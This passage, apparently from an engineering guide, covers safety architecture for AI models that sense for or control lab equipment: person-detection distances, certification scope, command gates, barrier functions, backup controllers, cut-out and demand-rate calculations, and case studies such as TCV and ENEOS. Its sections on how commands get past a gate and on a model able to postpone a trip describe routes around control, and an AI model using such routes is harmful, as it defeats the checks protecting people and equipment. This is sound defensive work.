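S is the separation distance, K is the approach speed and T is the system's overall response time. D_DS allows for how far a person can reach past the device before it responds, and Z covers supplementary allowances. K is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a moving hand or arm. If the faster speed gives a distance above 0.5 metres, the designer may use the walking speed instead, but the result must be at least 0.5 metres.

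A person at walking speed covers another 0.48 metres during 0.3 seconds of extra inference time. Waiting for several images can add more distance. For example, a builder might rely on a detection somewhere in nine images taken at ten per second, on a rig where the model takes 0.3 seconds and the safety logic and arm together take 0.5 seconds to stop.

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 1.6 m/s |
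|---|---|---|
| Safety logic and stopping the arm | 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
| Inference | 0.3 s | 0.48 m |
| Up to nine images | 0.9 s | 1.44 m |
| Total before D_DS and Z | 1.7 s | 2.72 m |

Using several images to reduce misses has taken more floor space than the model itself. In a small laboratory, a plain interlocked door may well be better.

T in the formula must be the longest response time, not the average. If a computer usually returns a result in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes a second while another program runs, T has to include the full second. Alternatively, the safety logic can stop the arm whenever no valid result arrives within 0.3 seconds. This keeps the distance short but causes more needless stops.

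A system that discards late results needs another safeguard, because a late result might be the only warning that a person is near. In NVIDIA's distance example, the decision maker skips old events to avoid acting on outdated information, but the example also goes to a safe state if its decisions are no longer fresh or if it loses contact with the program that supplies its events. By default, the contact check allows ten missed signals, two seconds apart. A person could walk 32 metres in those 20 seconds, so a builder who relied on that check alone would need a much shorter limit.

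According to BSI's *Safety of machinery. Positioning of safeguards* (2024), the new edition also includes a changing separation distance for mobile applications where people may approach from any direction. This matters if the rig's arm is later mounted on a vehicle, because the vehicle's movement can also reduce the distance between the arm and a person.

### What the certificates cover

Suppliers of person-detection systems often mention certification, but the certificate may cover the computer, the stopping function or the plan for the whole system. NVIDIA's February 2026 safety brief for the IGX Thor computer describes the chip's development process as compatible with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. For random hardware faults, NVIDIA gives a level of SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island. The brief lists an inspection report by TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. These claims concern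 the hardware and the safety software around the model, and they do not include a miss rate for any person detector that runs on the computer.

NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland inspected the "safety concept" for the trailer-loading example. This inspection does not certify a finished installation. NVIDIA's accredited inspection laboratory can examine how a partner has integrated the components, but the partner must then obtain final certification from an outside agency. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.2.1 of the blueprint as early access and warn that some features "should not be used in production".

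Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 robot arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all safety features at PL d. The arm adjusts its speed when it detects objects in its range, and the company markets it as "Physical AI". The company does not say in the announcement whether any learned component is part of the certified functions. "Range-based object detection" could also describe a conventional distance sensor, so the certificate is not good evidence that a neural network can reach PL d.

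A camera can be certified without having to recognise people. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes Sick's safeVisionary2, a PL c certified camera that measures distances with light and monitors a three-dimensional protective field. This avoids the problem of unusual poses and clothing, but a bottle trolley in the field could stop the arm just as a person would.

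LUIS sells a camera that uses deep learning to detect people and has adjustable warning zones and signal outputs. It is certified under the German test scheme GS-Bau-70. Warning a driver is a different function from stopping a machine automatically, so a buyer who wanted to wire the camera's output to the rig's arm would still need to ask for a Performance Level for that use. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* project, which aims at learned person detection for robots that share a workspace with people, is still at the prototype stage.

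None of these documents clearly assigns a Performance Level to a learned person detector. Before relying on one to trigger a stop, a buyer should ask the certifier which model version the certificate lists, which lighting, clothing and postures the tests included, and whether the stated failure rate includes failures to detect people or only hardware faults.

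## When the model proposes commands

A command gate works only if every command from the model has to pass through it. How well it protects the equipment then depends on what it checks. The options range from a list of permitted commands to a second controller that can take over.

### Lists, ranges and rate limits

The weakest useful gate is a list of allowed commands. The rig's list might let the model set the heater power, start and stop the pump, and move the arm between named positions. The gate refuses everything else, such as a change of operating mode. A short list is easy to review, but it allows "heater to 100%" at 89 °C just as it does at 30 °C.

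A fixed range, such as the 46% limit on heater power, also limits the values. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns that simple limits can inhibit a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using the component. This happens on the rig whenever the contents are cold. A good controller would use far more than 46% power to warm them, so the gate cuts each command to 46%. Warming then takes the same time whether a large neural network or a hand-operated switch issues the commands.

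A rate limit restricts how fast a value may change. If the heater power may rise by only one percentage point per second, a single wrong command has little effect before the next one corrects it. If the error persists, the heater can still go from 40% to 100% in a minute. The limit should apply only to increases. If it also slowed decreases, the heater would take 100 seconds to go from full power to zero, and would meanwhile supply enough heat to warm the contents by 7.5 °C, ignoring heat losses.

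| Gate | What it checks | Example on the rig | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed list | The type of command | Heater power yes, operating mode no | Any value of an allowed command |
| Fixed range | The value | Heater at most 46% | Values that are normal but wrong for this batch |
| Rate limit | The change since the last command | At most one percentage point more per second | A wrong command that persists |
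| State-dependent limit | The value, given the measured state | Less power as the contents approach 90 °C | Commands that look safe because a measurement is wrong |
| Backup controller | Whether the model should stay in control | Fixed heater power of 40% | Faults that the monitor misses |

### A limit that depends on the temperature

Fixed command limits work poorly for a reactor because the danger comes from its temperature, which responds only gradually to the heater. Full power is harmless at 30 °C but unsafe at 89 °C. For such systems, TR 5469 suggests control barrier functions, which limit the command according to how close the equipment is to the edge of its safe region.

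*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and automated equipment carries them out, gives the general form. The designer chooses a function h of the equipment's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The gate then permits only commands that satisfy this condition, where γ is a positive constant:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. On the rig, the margin is h = 90 − T. With γ = 0.005 per second, a margin of 10 °C may shrink by at most 0.05 °C per second. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so the condition becomes:

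0.15 u − 0.001 (T − 20) ≤ 0.005 (90 − T)

Solving for u gives the highest heater power that the gate may allow:

u ≤ [0.005 (90 − T) + 0.001 (T − 20)] / 0.15

The first term in the brackets is the warming still permitted, and the second replaces the heat lost to the room. Up to 70 °C, the formula gives 100% or more, so the gate doesn't restrict the heater. It allows 73% at 80 °C, 52% at 88 °C and, at 90 °C, 47%, which is just enough to hold that temperature.

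*Safe-SDL* recommends changing the model's command as little as possible. For one heater, this means using the lower of the model's command and the limit. For an arm with several joints and obstacles to avoid, the gate has to solve a small optimisation problem every time it receives a command.

If the model always requests 100%, the contents reach 80 °C after about nine minutes, only half a minute later than without a gate, and then level off at 90 °C. With the fixed limit of 46%, reaching 80 °C took 34 minutes. The new gate also doesn't interfere with normal control, because holding 80 °C takes only 40% of full power.

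The choice of γ determines how late the gate intervenes. At γ = 0.02, the gate would allow full power up to about 86 °C. Warming would be slightly faster, but there would be less time to compensate if the heater responded slowly or the gate missed a reading.

The method also assumes that a safe command is always available. On the rig, switching off the heater satisfies the condition at any temperature from 20 to 90 °C. But a reaction that released enough heat to warm the contents by more than 0.07 °C per second at 90 °C would keep raising their temperature even with the heater off. No gate on the heater could prevent that, so the rig would need active cooling.

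The formula is too lenient above 90 °C. At 100 °C, it still allows 20% power because the contents would cool at the required rate anyway. TR 5469 notes that limits of this type do not actively steer a system back to a safer region. An extra rule that switches the heater off whenever the reading is above 90 °C would cool the contents faster.

### A gate with a wrong thermometer

Suppose the gate's thermometer reads 15 °C low and the model still requests 100%. The gate then uses T − 15 in its formula instead of T, so the contents actually warm at this rate:

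dT/dt = 0.005 (105 − T) − 0.015

The rate is zero at T = 102 °C. The gate reads 87 °C and allows 55% power, as designed, while the contents stay 12 °C above the working limit. The extra rule doesn't help because the reading never exceeds 90 °C. The independent cut-out doesn't trip either, because its limit is 105 °C.

If the thermometer reads b degrees low, the contents settle at 90 + 0.8b °C. A builder can use this to choose a margin. If the probe may read up to 2 °C low, the gate needs a limit of 88.4 °C instead of 90 °C to keep the contents at or below 90 °C.

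If only the model's thermometer is wrong, however, a gate with an accurate thermometer can still limit the power. The model may request full power at 88 °C because its thermometer reads 73 °C, but the gate allows only 52%. A gate that uses the model's thermometer has the same wrong reading, so it can't correct for the error.

The gate also relies on its model of the plant, here the numbers 0.15 and 0.001 in the formula. If a technician fits a heater that adds 0.18 °C per second and nobody updates the gate, the contents settle at 92.4 °C. A reaction that adds 0.05 °C per second would take them to 100 °C. In both cases, the extra rule would keep the contents close to 90 °C because the thermometer still reads correctly. A gate therefore benefits from a simple rule that does not use the plant model. However, no rule that relies on the thermometer can correct a wrong reading.

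*Safe-SDL* claims that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting past several independent layers of protection. The thermometer that reads low is a counterexample if the layers share it. The framework first simulates a command in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory kept up to date with sensor data, and then applies the barrier function. If both use the same low reading, both would allow too much heat. The framework's remedy is to compare predicted and observed results and investigate if they keep differing. The rig's plausibility check on heater power would raise an alarm here, because steady power of 55% implies 102 °C while the thermometer reads 87 °C.

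### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture can take control away from the model, whereas a gate only limits its commands. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well (here, the model), a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the equipment gets too close to an unsafe state. TR 5469 describes the same arrangement without using the name. The backup it describes is either an alternative controller or a "failsafe null action" such as switching the power off.

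The rig's backup could be a fixed heater power of 40%. The contents then settle at 80 °C whatever the thermometer reads, so the backup works even when the thermometer has caused the problem. Starting from 102 °C, the contents fall below 90 °C in about 13 minutes. Switching the heater off would cool them faster, but it might ruin a batch that solidifies when it gets cold.

The monitor must switch early enough for the backup to work. The rig's equation leaves out heat stored in the heater. If the hot metal warms the contents by another 4 °C after the power goes off, switching at 88 °C lets them reach 92 °C. If the arm moves at 1 m/s and can decelerate at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop, so a monitor that acts when the arm is 0.1 m from a person acts too late. TR 5469 therefore requires the switching decision to ensure that the equipment can still reach a safe state without crossing a limit.

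A monitor can check the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. For a heater command, it is best to check the output, because an input monitor looks for unfamiliar data, and a model can also give a bad command in a familiar situation. TR 5469 allows the monitor to contain AI, provided the designer considers how independent it is of the model. A bench heater hardly needs an AI monitor, because comparing the command with a known limit is enough.

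Switching back also needs a rule, and the backup should keep control until someone has found out why it had to take over. Suppose instead that the monitor switches to the backup at 88 °C and returns control to the model at 80 °C. If the model always requests full power and the backup is "heater off", the contents cool for about two minutes and then warm for a minute and a half, and the rig changes controllers about 33 times an hour. This wears out the relay and hides the fact that the model never works properly near the limit.

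TR 5469's third option is to run several models and combine their outputs by voting. The document recommends making the models as different as possible, for instance by using different development teams, training data and hardware. On the rig, three models trained on the same successful batches might agree on the wrong heater setting, so voting is a poor substitute for a gate.

### Requests to a process plant

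NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation technology, publishes a recommendation on letting outside software influence a plant. The document, NE 178, Verification of Request, covers software that analyses a plant from outside the core control system and sends recommendations back. NAMUR lists the current edition under March 2025.

Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, describe the steps in the draft. For a request from the rig's model to heat the batch to 85 °C, they would work as follows:

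1. Authentication and authorisation establish that the request comes from the model and that the model may make requests.
2. Verification tests the request against the plant owner's rules, such as "the target is at most 90 °C".
3. Mapping translates the request into a change of the controller's temperature target, so the model doesn't need to know the plant's internal addresses.
4. Acceptance checks whether the plant is ready. The rig might have to be in automatic mode with liquid in the vessel.
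5. Mapping verification checks whether each resulting change makes sense and is possible. If one is not, the system rejects the whole request.

The system sends feedback to the model and logs every request. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the published version keeps these five steps, and the feedback does not reveal the plant's internal structure.

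Pakala and Diedrich tested the idea on a water tank. An outside application could ask to close the inlet valve, but the system refused if the water level was below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. With limits of 20 and 80 cm, for example, it would refuse the request at 45 cm and accept it at 55 cm. Both requests are worded identically and come from an authorised sender, so the system can tell them apart only by checking the plant's state.

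Hiding the plant's structure protects the owner's know-how, but it can make a learning model less useful. If the model only learns that the system has refused its request, it may keep sending similar ones. The system could instead give a general reason, such as "level too low", without revealing addresses or exact limits.

NE 178 suits occasional requests. NE 194, which NAMUR lists under November 2024, is closer to the case of a model that adjusts a set-point every few seconds. It specifies an interface for external controllers that send set-points to a control system. According to NAMUR, the interface checks values against configurable limits, gradients and freeze times, and a watchdog monitors whether the external application is available. The interface also manages the application's write access and defines what takes over when the application switches off.

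A freeze time limits how long a value may stay unchanged before the system treats it as invalid. Suppose the gate's thermometer reading sticks at 60 °C while the heater is at full power. Without a freeze time, the gate would keep allowing full power, and the contents would reach the cut-out's 105 °C limit in just under nine minutes. But the contents should warm by about 3 °C in the first 30 seconds, so a gate with a 30-second freeze time would detect the fault while they were still well below 90 °C.

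NE 178 and NE 194 are recommendations for ordinary control. A gate built to them does not qualify for a Safety Integrity Level unless its builder also meets the requirements for a safety function.

### Cooling systems with a local check

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how people carried out the recommendations of Google's first system, from 2016, before the company moved to direct control. According to Google and DeepMind staff quoted by IT Brief Australia, the newer system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes and looks for the settings that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The local control system verifies these settings before implementing them.

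*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) describes the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself". People no longer approved each change, but if the local system could refuse the model's commands, the model was still only proposing them. The model's role is the same whether a person or a program checks its commands, although a person and a program may catch different errors.

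MIT Technology Review puts the savings from the earlier system at around 40% of cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites savings of 14–21% at a production data centre where the controller learned from recorded data instead of experimenting on the plant (offline reinforcement learning). These figures show that a learned controller can save energy on real equipment, but they don't show how much its safety checks contribute.

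*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings with the building management provider Trane Technologies. The learner adjusted the targets of a trusted controller instead of operating the cooling plant directly. The experiments constrained both the system's actions and future sensor readings. The system could guarantee that its actions stayed within limits, but it could only predict whether the readings would. On the rig, "at most 46% power" is an action limit, and "at most 90 °C" is a sensor limit. A barrier function converts the temperature limit into a power limit, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the thermometer and the plant model.

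*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, includes a comparison directly relevant to gates. One method trained a controller by imitation, then corrected the actions it proposed. This method had far fewer temperature violations than one that discouraged violations through the training reward, and it still saved a substantial amount of power. Some of the improvement may have come from the imitation training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections. The review also finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

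*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) recommends evaluating commands in a digital twin before they reach a data centre. This could reveal effects that a limit on a single value would miss, such as two cooling units working against each other. As in the laboratory, however, a twin that copies a wrong sensor reading will approve the wrong command.

Because energy savings alone are weak evidence of how well a gate works, a useful trial would also report how often the equipment exceeded its limits with and without the gate, how often the gate intervened and how much it reduced performance. For a model that always requests 100% on the rig, the contents are calculated to pass 90 °C after ten and a half minutes without the gate and never to pass it with the gate. The gate intervenes continuously from about the seventh minute and delays reaching 80 °C by half a minute. Sensor noise and uneven heating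 would make measurements on a real reactor less clear-cut, so a builder should not treat such a calculation as a test result.

### Two gates for a robot

A reactor's heater has one main limit, but a robot can cause harm through movements that are each physically safe. For example, the rig's arm could mix acid and bleach without exceeding its speed limit or touching anyone.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen et al., 2026) proposes two gates for robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks trained for a wide range of tasks. A decision gate checks the plan before the robot starts, and could reject a plan to pour acid into bleach. An action gate checks each motion command before it reaches the motors, and would slow the arm if someone stepped in front of it. No command may bypass the action gate, even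 if the decision gate has approved the plan.

The main opposing view is that developers should train the model itself to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that training can improve typical behaviour but argue that it leaves nothing to stop an unsafe action in situations the model handles badly. A trained model could still work well with an action gate, since it would trigger the gate less often.

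The two gates can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with the fixed rule "no hot object near a child" might reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. They suggest the decision gate should let the robot continue if the action gate can keep it far enough away, for example 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. If the action gate can't maintain that distance, the decision gate has to intervene.

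Two gates that each add a safety margin can also block normal work. If the rig's decision gate subtracts 5 °C from the 90 °C limit and the action gate subtracts another 5 °C, a recipe that needs 82 °C will never run. The builder should apply each margin once, in the gate that can enforce it most accurately.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the decision gate may need a foundation model to interpret a plan. Such a gate may share training data with the model it checks and make the same mistakes. It may also be slow, in which case they suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits until the decision is ready. A learned decision gate is not a command gate in the sense used here. On the rig, a fixed table of incompatible chemicals and a record of each vessel's contents would be easier to verify than a learned gate. A learned checker could then reject plans that the table allows, but not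 approve one that it forbids.

The proposal is a position paper and reports no measurements on robots. Its examples show why one gate is not always enough, but they do not show how many accidents a second gate would prevent.

### How commands get past the gate

Some gates check only whether a command has the right form. *Safe-SDL* uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one. One of its examples is a pipette that moves along the x, y and then z axes to reach a vessel, and withdraws in the reverse order. If the pipette moves sideways before it has risen along z, the tip can hit the vessel's wall. Each movement is correctly written and within its range, so the gate also has to check the order.

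A command can also reach the equipment without passing through the gate. The pump may have its own web page, or the controller may load recipe files that the model can edit. On instruments with SiLA 2 or LADS interfaces, the gate should be the only client allowed to change set-points, because a model with its own access rights could bypass it.

The supplier can also add a side path. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other US and foreign agencies, warns that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises operators to demand details of these features and the ability to switch them off. It also prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to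 the plant's network. This works well for a model in the sensing role, but a model that proposes commands needs a return path, which should lead only to the gate.

Even a correct check can be out of date when the command takes effect. If the gate checked the rig only every five minutes, the interval used at Google's data centres, it could correctly allow full power at 70 °C, but the contents would be at 96 °C by the next check. Five minutes may be fine for a large building with its own local controllers, but a small reactor needs a check every second or so.

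Another client can also change the equipment between the check and the action. For example, a request to add 200 ml is safe when the vessel has 300 ml of free space, but if a second program adds 150 ml while the gate is simulating the request, carrying it out overflows the vessel by 50 ml. *Safe-SDL* therefore locks the equipment, records its state, simulates and tests the command, carries it out and confirms the result. The lock doesn't stop a person from pouring in liquid by hand, so the gate should read the level again just before it starts the pump.

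A gate that only blocks new commands may leave a dangerous earlier one active, for example if a model sets the heater to full power and then crashes. If that happens at 60 °C, the contents pass 90 °C in just over five minutes. To prevent this, the gate has to keep checking the heater setting against the current temperature, and a watchdog has to switch to the backup when the model stops responding.

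CISA asks operators to define thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to ensure every process using AI can go back to conventional automation or manual operation. It advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. It also says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, so a language model should not serve as the rig's gate.

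Manual operation is a fallback only if someone who can run the equipment is present. CISA warns that people can lose manual skills when they rely heavily on AI. An operator who has not heated a batch by hand for a year may have to take over when the contents are already at 88 °C and the screen shows the model's last ten commands. For a rig that runs overnight, the builder should choose an automatic backup and have the operators practise manual control during the day.

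## When the model drives the actuators directly

A command gate needs time to check each command and a rule for judging it. If the control loop is too fast or no simple rule exists, designers may connect the model directly to the actuators. Nothing then checks the commands, so the protection has to act on the equipment.

### A tokamak that leaves little time for checks

TCV is a research tokamak in Switzerland, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a hot plasma. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator and then let it set the voltages of all 19 of TCV's control coils 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging take up half of each cycle, so the network has only 50 microseconds to compute its commands.

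This speed is necessary because the plasma is stretched vertically, which helps it hold its heat but also makes it unstable. The most stretched plasma in the experiments had an instability growth rate of over 1,400 per second, so a small vertical displacement would become about 2.7 times as large every 0.7 milliseconds. If a gate spent 5 milliseconds simulating a command, the displacement would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

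Some checks are still fast enough to use, since a processor can compare 19 voltages with fixed limits in well under a microsecond. But this is a weak test, because whether a voltage steadies the plasma depends on the plasma's position and on the other 18 coils. A policy (a trained controller) that turns camera images into arm movements is similarly hard to check, because whether a movement is safe depends on the scene. A checker that could interpret the scene would probably be another learned model.

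Direct control also saves design work. The conventional method combines precomputed coil currents, several controllers and a real-time estimate of the plasma's shape. Each new shape requires substantial engineering. Degrave and colleagues replaced all of this with one network. For a new shape, they mainly changed the training objectives, and training usually took one to three days.

A conventional controller still formed the plasma and handed over to the network at a preset time. The network then kept control for up to about a second. In one experiment, which included several changes of shape and position, the handover came after 0.087 seconds and the network's typical shape error was 0.75 cm, against a target of 2 cm. The control was good, but runs this short can't show whether a fault would occur once a month.

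Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that the network avoids disruptions (sudden collapses of the plasma). For tokamaks that can't tolerate some kinds of disruption, they call for a protection layer such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to a US tokamak and places the learned controller inside the existing plasma control system.

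### Setting the rig's cut-out

A model wired directly to the rig's heater can command full power for as long as the model runs. A relay welded shut would have the same effect, so the cut-out must be able to stop a heater at full power whatever the cause. Its trip temperature must be low enough to allow for errors and delays before the trip and for heat that reaches the contents afterwards.

| Contribution | Temperature |
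|---|---|
| Trip setting | 105 °C |
| Probe reads up to 3 °C low | + 3 °C |
| Response time of 10 seconds, at 0.065 °C per second | + 0.65 °C |
| Heat stored in the heater | + 8 °C |
| Highest temperature of the contents | 116.65 °C |

At 105 °C and full power, the rig's equation gives a rate of 0.15 − 0.001 × 85 = 0.065 °C per second. The figure for stored heat is also for full power. At half power, the heater's metal would be cooler and would add only about half as much heat.

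The contents peak near 116.7 °C, just over 3 °C below the decomposition temperature, but that margin is easy to lose. If a technician puts the probe in a thick protective sleeve that increases its response time from 10 to 60 seconds, the peak rises to 119.9 °C. A software option that let the model postpone a trip by 50 seconds would have the same effect.

A trip at 100 °C would lower the peak to 111.7 °C. It would also stop the heater whenever the model let the contents get slightly hotter than 100 °C, and each stop might ruin a batch. If this happens often, the operators will want to raise the setting again, but according to the table they can raise it by only about 3 °C.

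The calculation holds only if no command from the model can delay, suspend or reset the trip. The cut-out therefore needs its own probe, its own contactor in series with the heater's relay, and a manual reset button. If it reset itself at 100 °C while the model kept commanding full power, the contents would cool from about 114 to 100 °C in under three minutes and reach 105 °C again about a minute and a half later. The cut-out would trip about 15 times an hour, possibly without anyone noticing.

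The model could still hold the contents at 104 °C all night and spoil the batch without a single trip.

### More demands on the same cut-out

When a model calls on the cut-out more often, the added risk depends partly on how often someone tests the cut-out. Suppose the builder fits a cheaper cut-out with 10⁻⁵ undetected dangerous failures per hour, or 0.0876 a year, and a technician tests it once a year. If its contactor welds shut, the failure stays hidden until the next test, and nothing will cut the heating if the contents overheat before then.

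The risk from such a failure depends on how long it stays hidden. Suppose the failure occurs s years before the next test and demands arrive at random, on average D times a year. The chance of at least one demand before the test is 1 − e^(−Ds). A failure is about equally likely at any point in the test interval T, so s can be anything from 0 to T. Averaging over that range and multiplying by the failure rate λ gives the frequency of hazardous events, H:

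H = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

If a conventional controller overheats the contents once in ten years, D is 0.1 and H is 0.0042 a year, or one hazardous event in about 240 years. If a model overheats them twice a year with the same cut-out, H is 0.050 a year, or one hazardous event in 20 years, which is about 12 times as frequent.

The formula applies to a single-channel cut-out and assumes that:

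- demands arrive at random and at a constant average rate
- they are independent of the cut-out's failures
- the yearly test finds every failure, and the technician repairs it at once
- two failures within one test interval are too rare to matter
- each failure leads to at most one accident, because people then discover it

The second assumption may be the weakest, because a voltage surge could weld the cut-out's contactor and upset the model's computer at the same time. The true frequency would then be higher.

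Practitioners often use simpler calculations. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the approximation λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2)), which treats every failure as hidden for half the test interval. The simplest method multiplies the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand (λT/2, here 0.044).

| Demands per year | Formula above | King's approximation | Simple multiplication |
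|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0042 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.53 |

The three methods agree when demands are rare. At 12 demands a year, simple multiplication predicts an accident about every two years, although the cut-out fails only once in 11 years. In *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive restricts the λT/2 formula to at most one demand a year and at most two per proof test. Simple multiplication overestimates the accident rate, and King shows that it can make a company pay for a SIL 2 function when SIL 1 would be enough. His example is a pressure trip with about 22 demands a year in an oil and gas plant.

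Accidents cannot happen more often than the cut-out fails, however often the model overheats the contents. A cut-out with a low failure rate therefore protects against a bad model better than one that relies on rarely being needed.

### Keeping the demand rate under control

Testing more often can compensate for more demands. In the formula, the test interval appears only in the product DT, so at two demands a year the technician would have to test every 18 days to get back to 0.0042 accidents a year. Monthly tests would give 0.0069.

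This soon becomes impractical. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) calculate in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that a pressure safety function with 20 demands a year would need about 36 tests a year to meet their target. They consider this unrealistic for many plants and expect it to wear out the devices. They suggest giving credit for successful responses to real demands as well as for scheduled tests.

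A response counts as a test only if someone checks what happened. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, make this a condition for systems with two channels. If the rig had two contactors in series and one had welded, the other would still switch off the heater. The trip would look successful, and the rig would continue with only one working contactor unless a technician examined both.

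More frequent demands can also change the requirements. Lundteigen and colleagues explain that, under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function may have a single channel if it faces at most one demand a year, but must tolerate one hardware fault if it faces more. A single-channel cut-out that met the standard with the old controller may therefore no longer meet it with the model.

The rig's designer has to assume a demand rate before the model has run on the real equipment. According to *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, by the functional safety company exida, if demands are more frequent than assumed, the accident rate can exceed the tolerable limit by nearly ten times, even though the safety function meets its specification. exida recommends never assuming fewer than one demand in ten years.

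Counting trips can quickly show that the assumed demand rate is wrong. If the true rate were one demand in ten years, the chance of two or more in the first year would be about 0.5%. An operator who sees two trips in the first year should therefore discard the assumed rate and recalculate, instead of just resetting the cut-out.

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) states the same requirement as a limit on failures. To keep demands to one a year, the equipment and its control system must together fail dangerously no more than once a year. A model that sends a heater command every second sends 31.5 million a year. Those commands may cause at most one overheating, and none in a year when the relay welds, because the weld is already that year's one dangerous failure.

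### Four years on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa since 2022. The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not handled this task well.

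Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies introduced the model. They trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months, the model only made recommendations, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. After that, the model controlled the valves directly.

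From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model controlled the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the model's formal adoption after almost a year of trials in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. By 2026 the model had run for more than four years.

The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the model and return to conventional control, and rule-based limits constrained its commands. If a separate component enforces those limits, that component is a command gate and the model only proposes commands, even though Yokogawa calls the arrangement direct control. Control Global doesn't report whether the limits are enforced separately, so a company that copies the arrangement should settle this first.

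The record is long for a learned controller, but it doesn't show that dangerous errors are very rare. With no takeovers in 840 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the takeover rate is 3/840 per hour, or about 31 a year. ENEOS says there were no model-related problems in more than four years. If that is right, the limit falls to about 0.75 a year, still well above the one demand in ten years assumed for the rig's conventional controller.

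Neither account gives the number of times the limits changed a command or an interlock acted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stability came from the model and how much from the limits and interlocks. The companies also report about 40% less steam use than with manual control, but that figure comes from one distillation column, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage.

### When switching off is not safe

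A device has to fail in the direction that is safe for its equipment. As NTNU point out in their discussion of fail-safe design, a valve that closes on a fault is wrong for equipment that is safe only when the valve is open. In the flare system that Lundteigen and colleagues describe, the safety function opens a valve to release gas from a drum, and pressure would build up if the valve stayed closed.

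Suppose another batch in the rig produces enough heat to warm itself by 0.12 °C per second. At 80 °C, it loses only 0.06 °C per second to the room, so a cooling pump has to remove the rest even with the heater off. If someone withdrew the model's authority by cutting all power, the cooling pump would stop, and the batch would reach 120 °C after about 18 minutes and keep warming towards 140 °C.

The pump should instead go to full flow when it loses the model's signal. If full flow removes 0.10 °C per second, the contents cool towards 40 °C. The pump and its power supply become part of the safety function, so the builder must include them when calculating that function's failure rate. Unlike a broken heater wire, which stops the heating, a broken pump wire stops the protection, so the pump needs a backup supply and regular checks that it can start.

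When a robot arm is holding a flask, the gripper can matter as much as the brakes. A vacuum gripper may drop the flask when its pump stops, while a spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power.

Even an arm that keeps its grip on the flask may stop at a bad moment. Suppose it is pouring 100 ml into the reactor at 20 ml per second. If it freezes after two seconds, it has poured only 40 ml, but the flask stays tilted and much more may run out. The arm has to turn the flask upright before it stops, unless someone is in its way.

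Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore recommends approved exit states for robots, meaning defined conditions for the equipment to reach when the controlling software loses its authority. A single exit state is rarely enough, because the right one depends on what the equipment is doing. For the rig, the list could begin like this:

| Action under way | Exit when the model loses authority | What must keep working |
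|---|---|---|
| Heating a batch that produces no heat | Heater and feed pump off | Nothing |
| Running a reaction that produces heat | Heater and feed pump off, cooling at full flow | Cooling pump and backup supply |
| Moving the empty arm | Controlled halt, then motor power off | Drive until the halt, then brakes |
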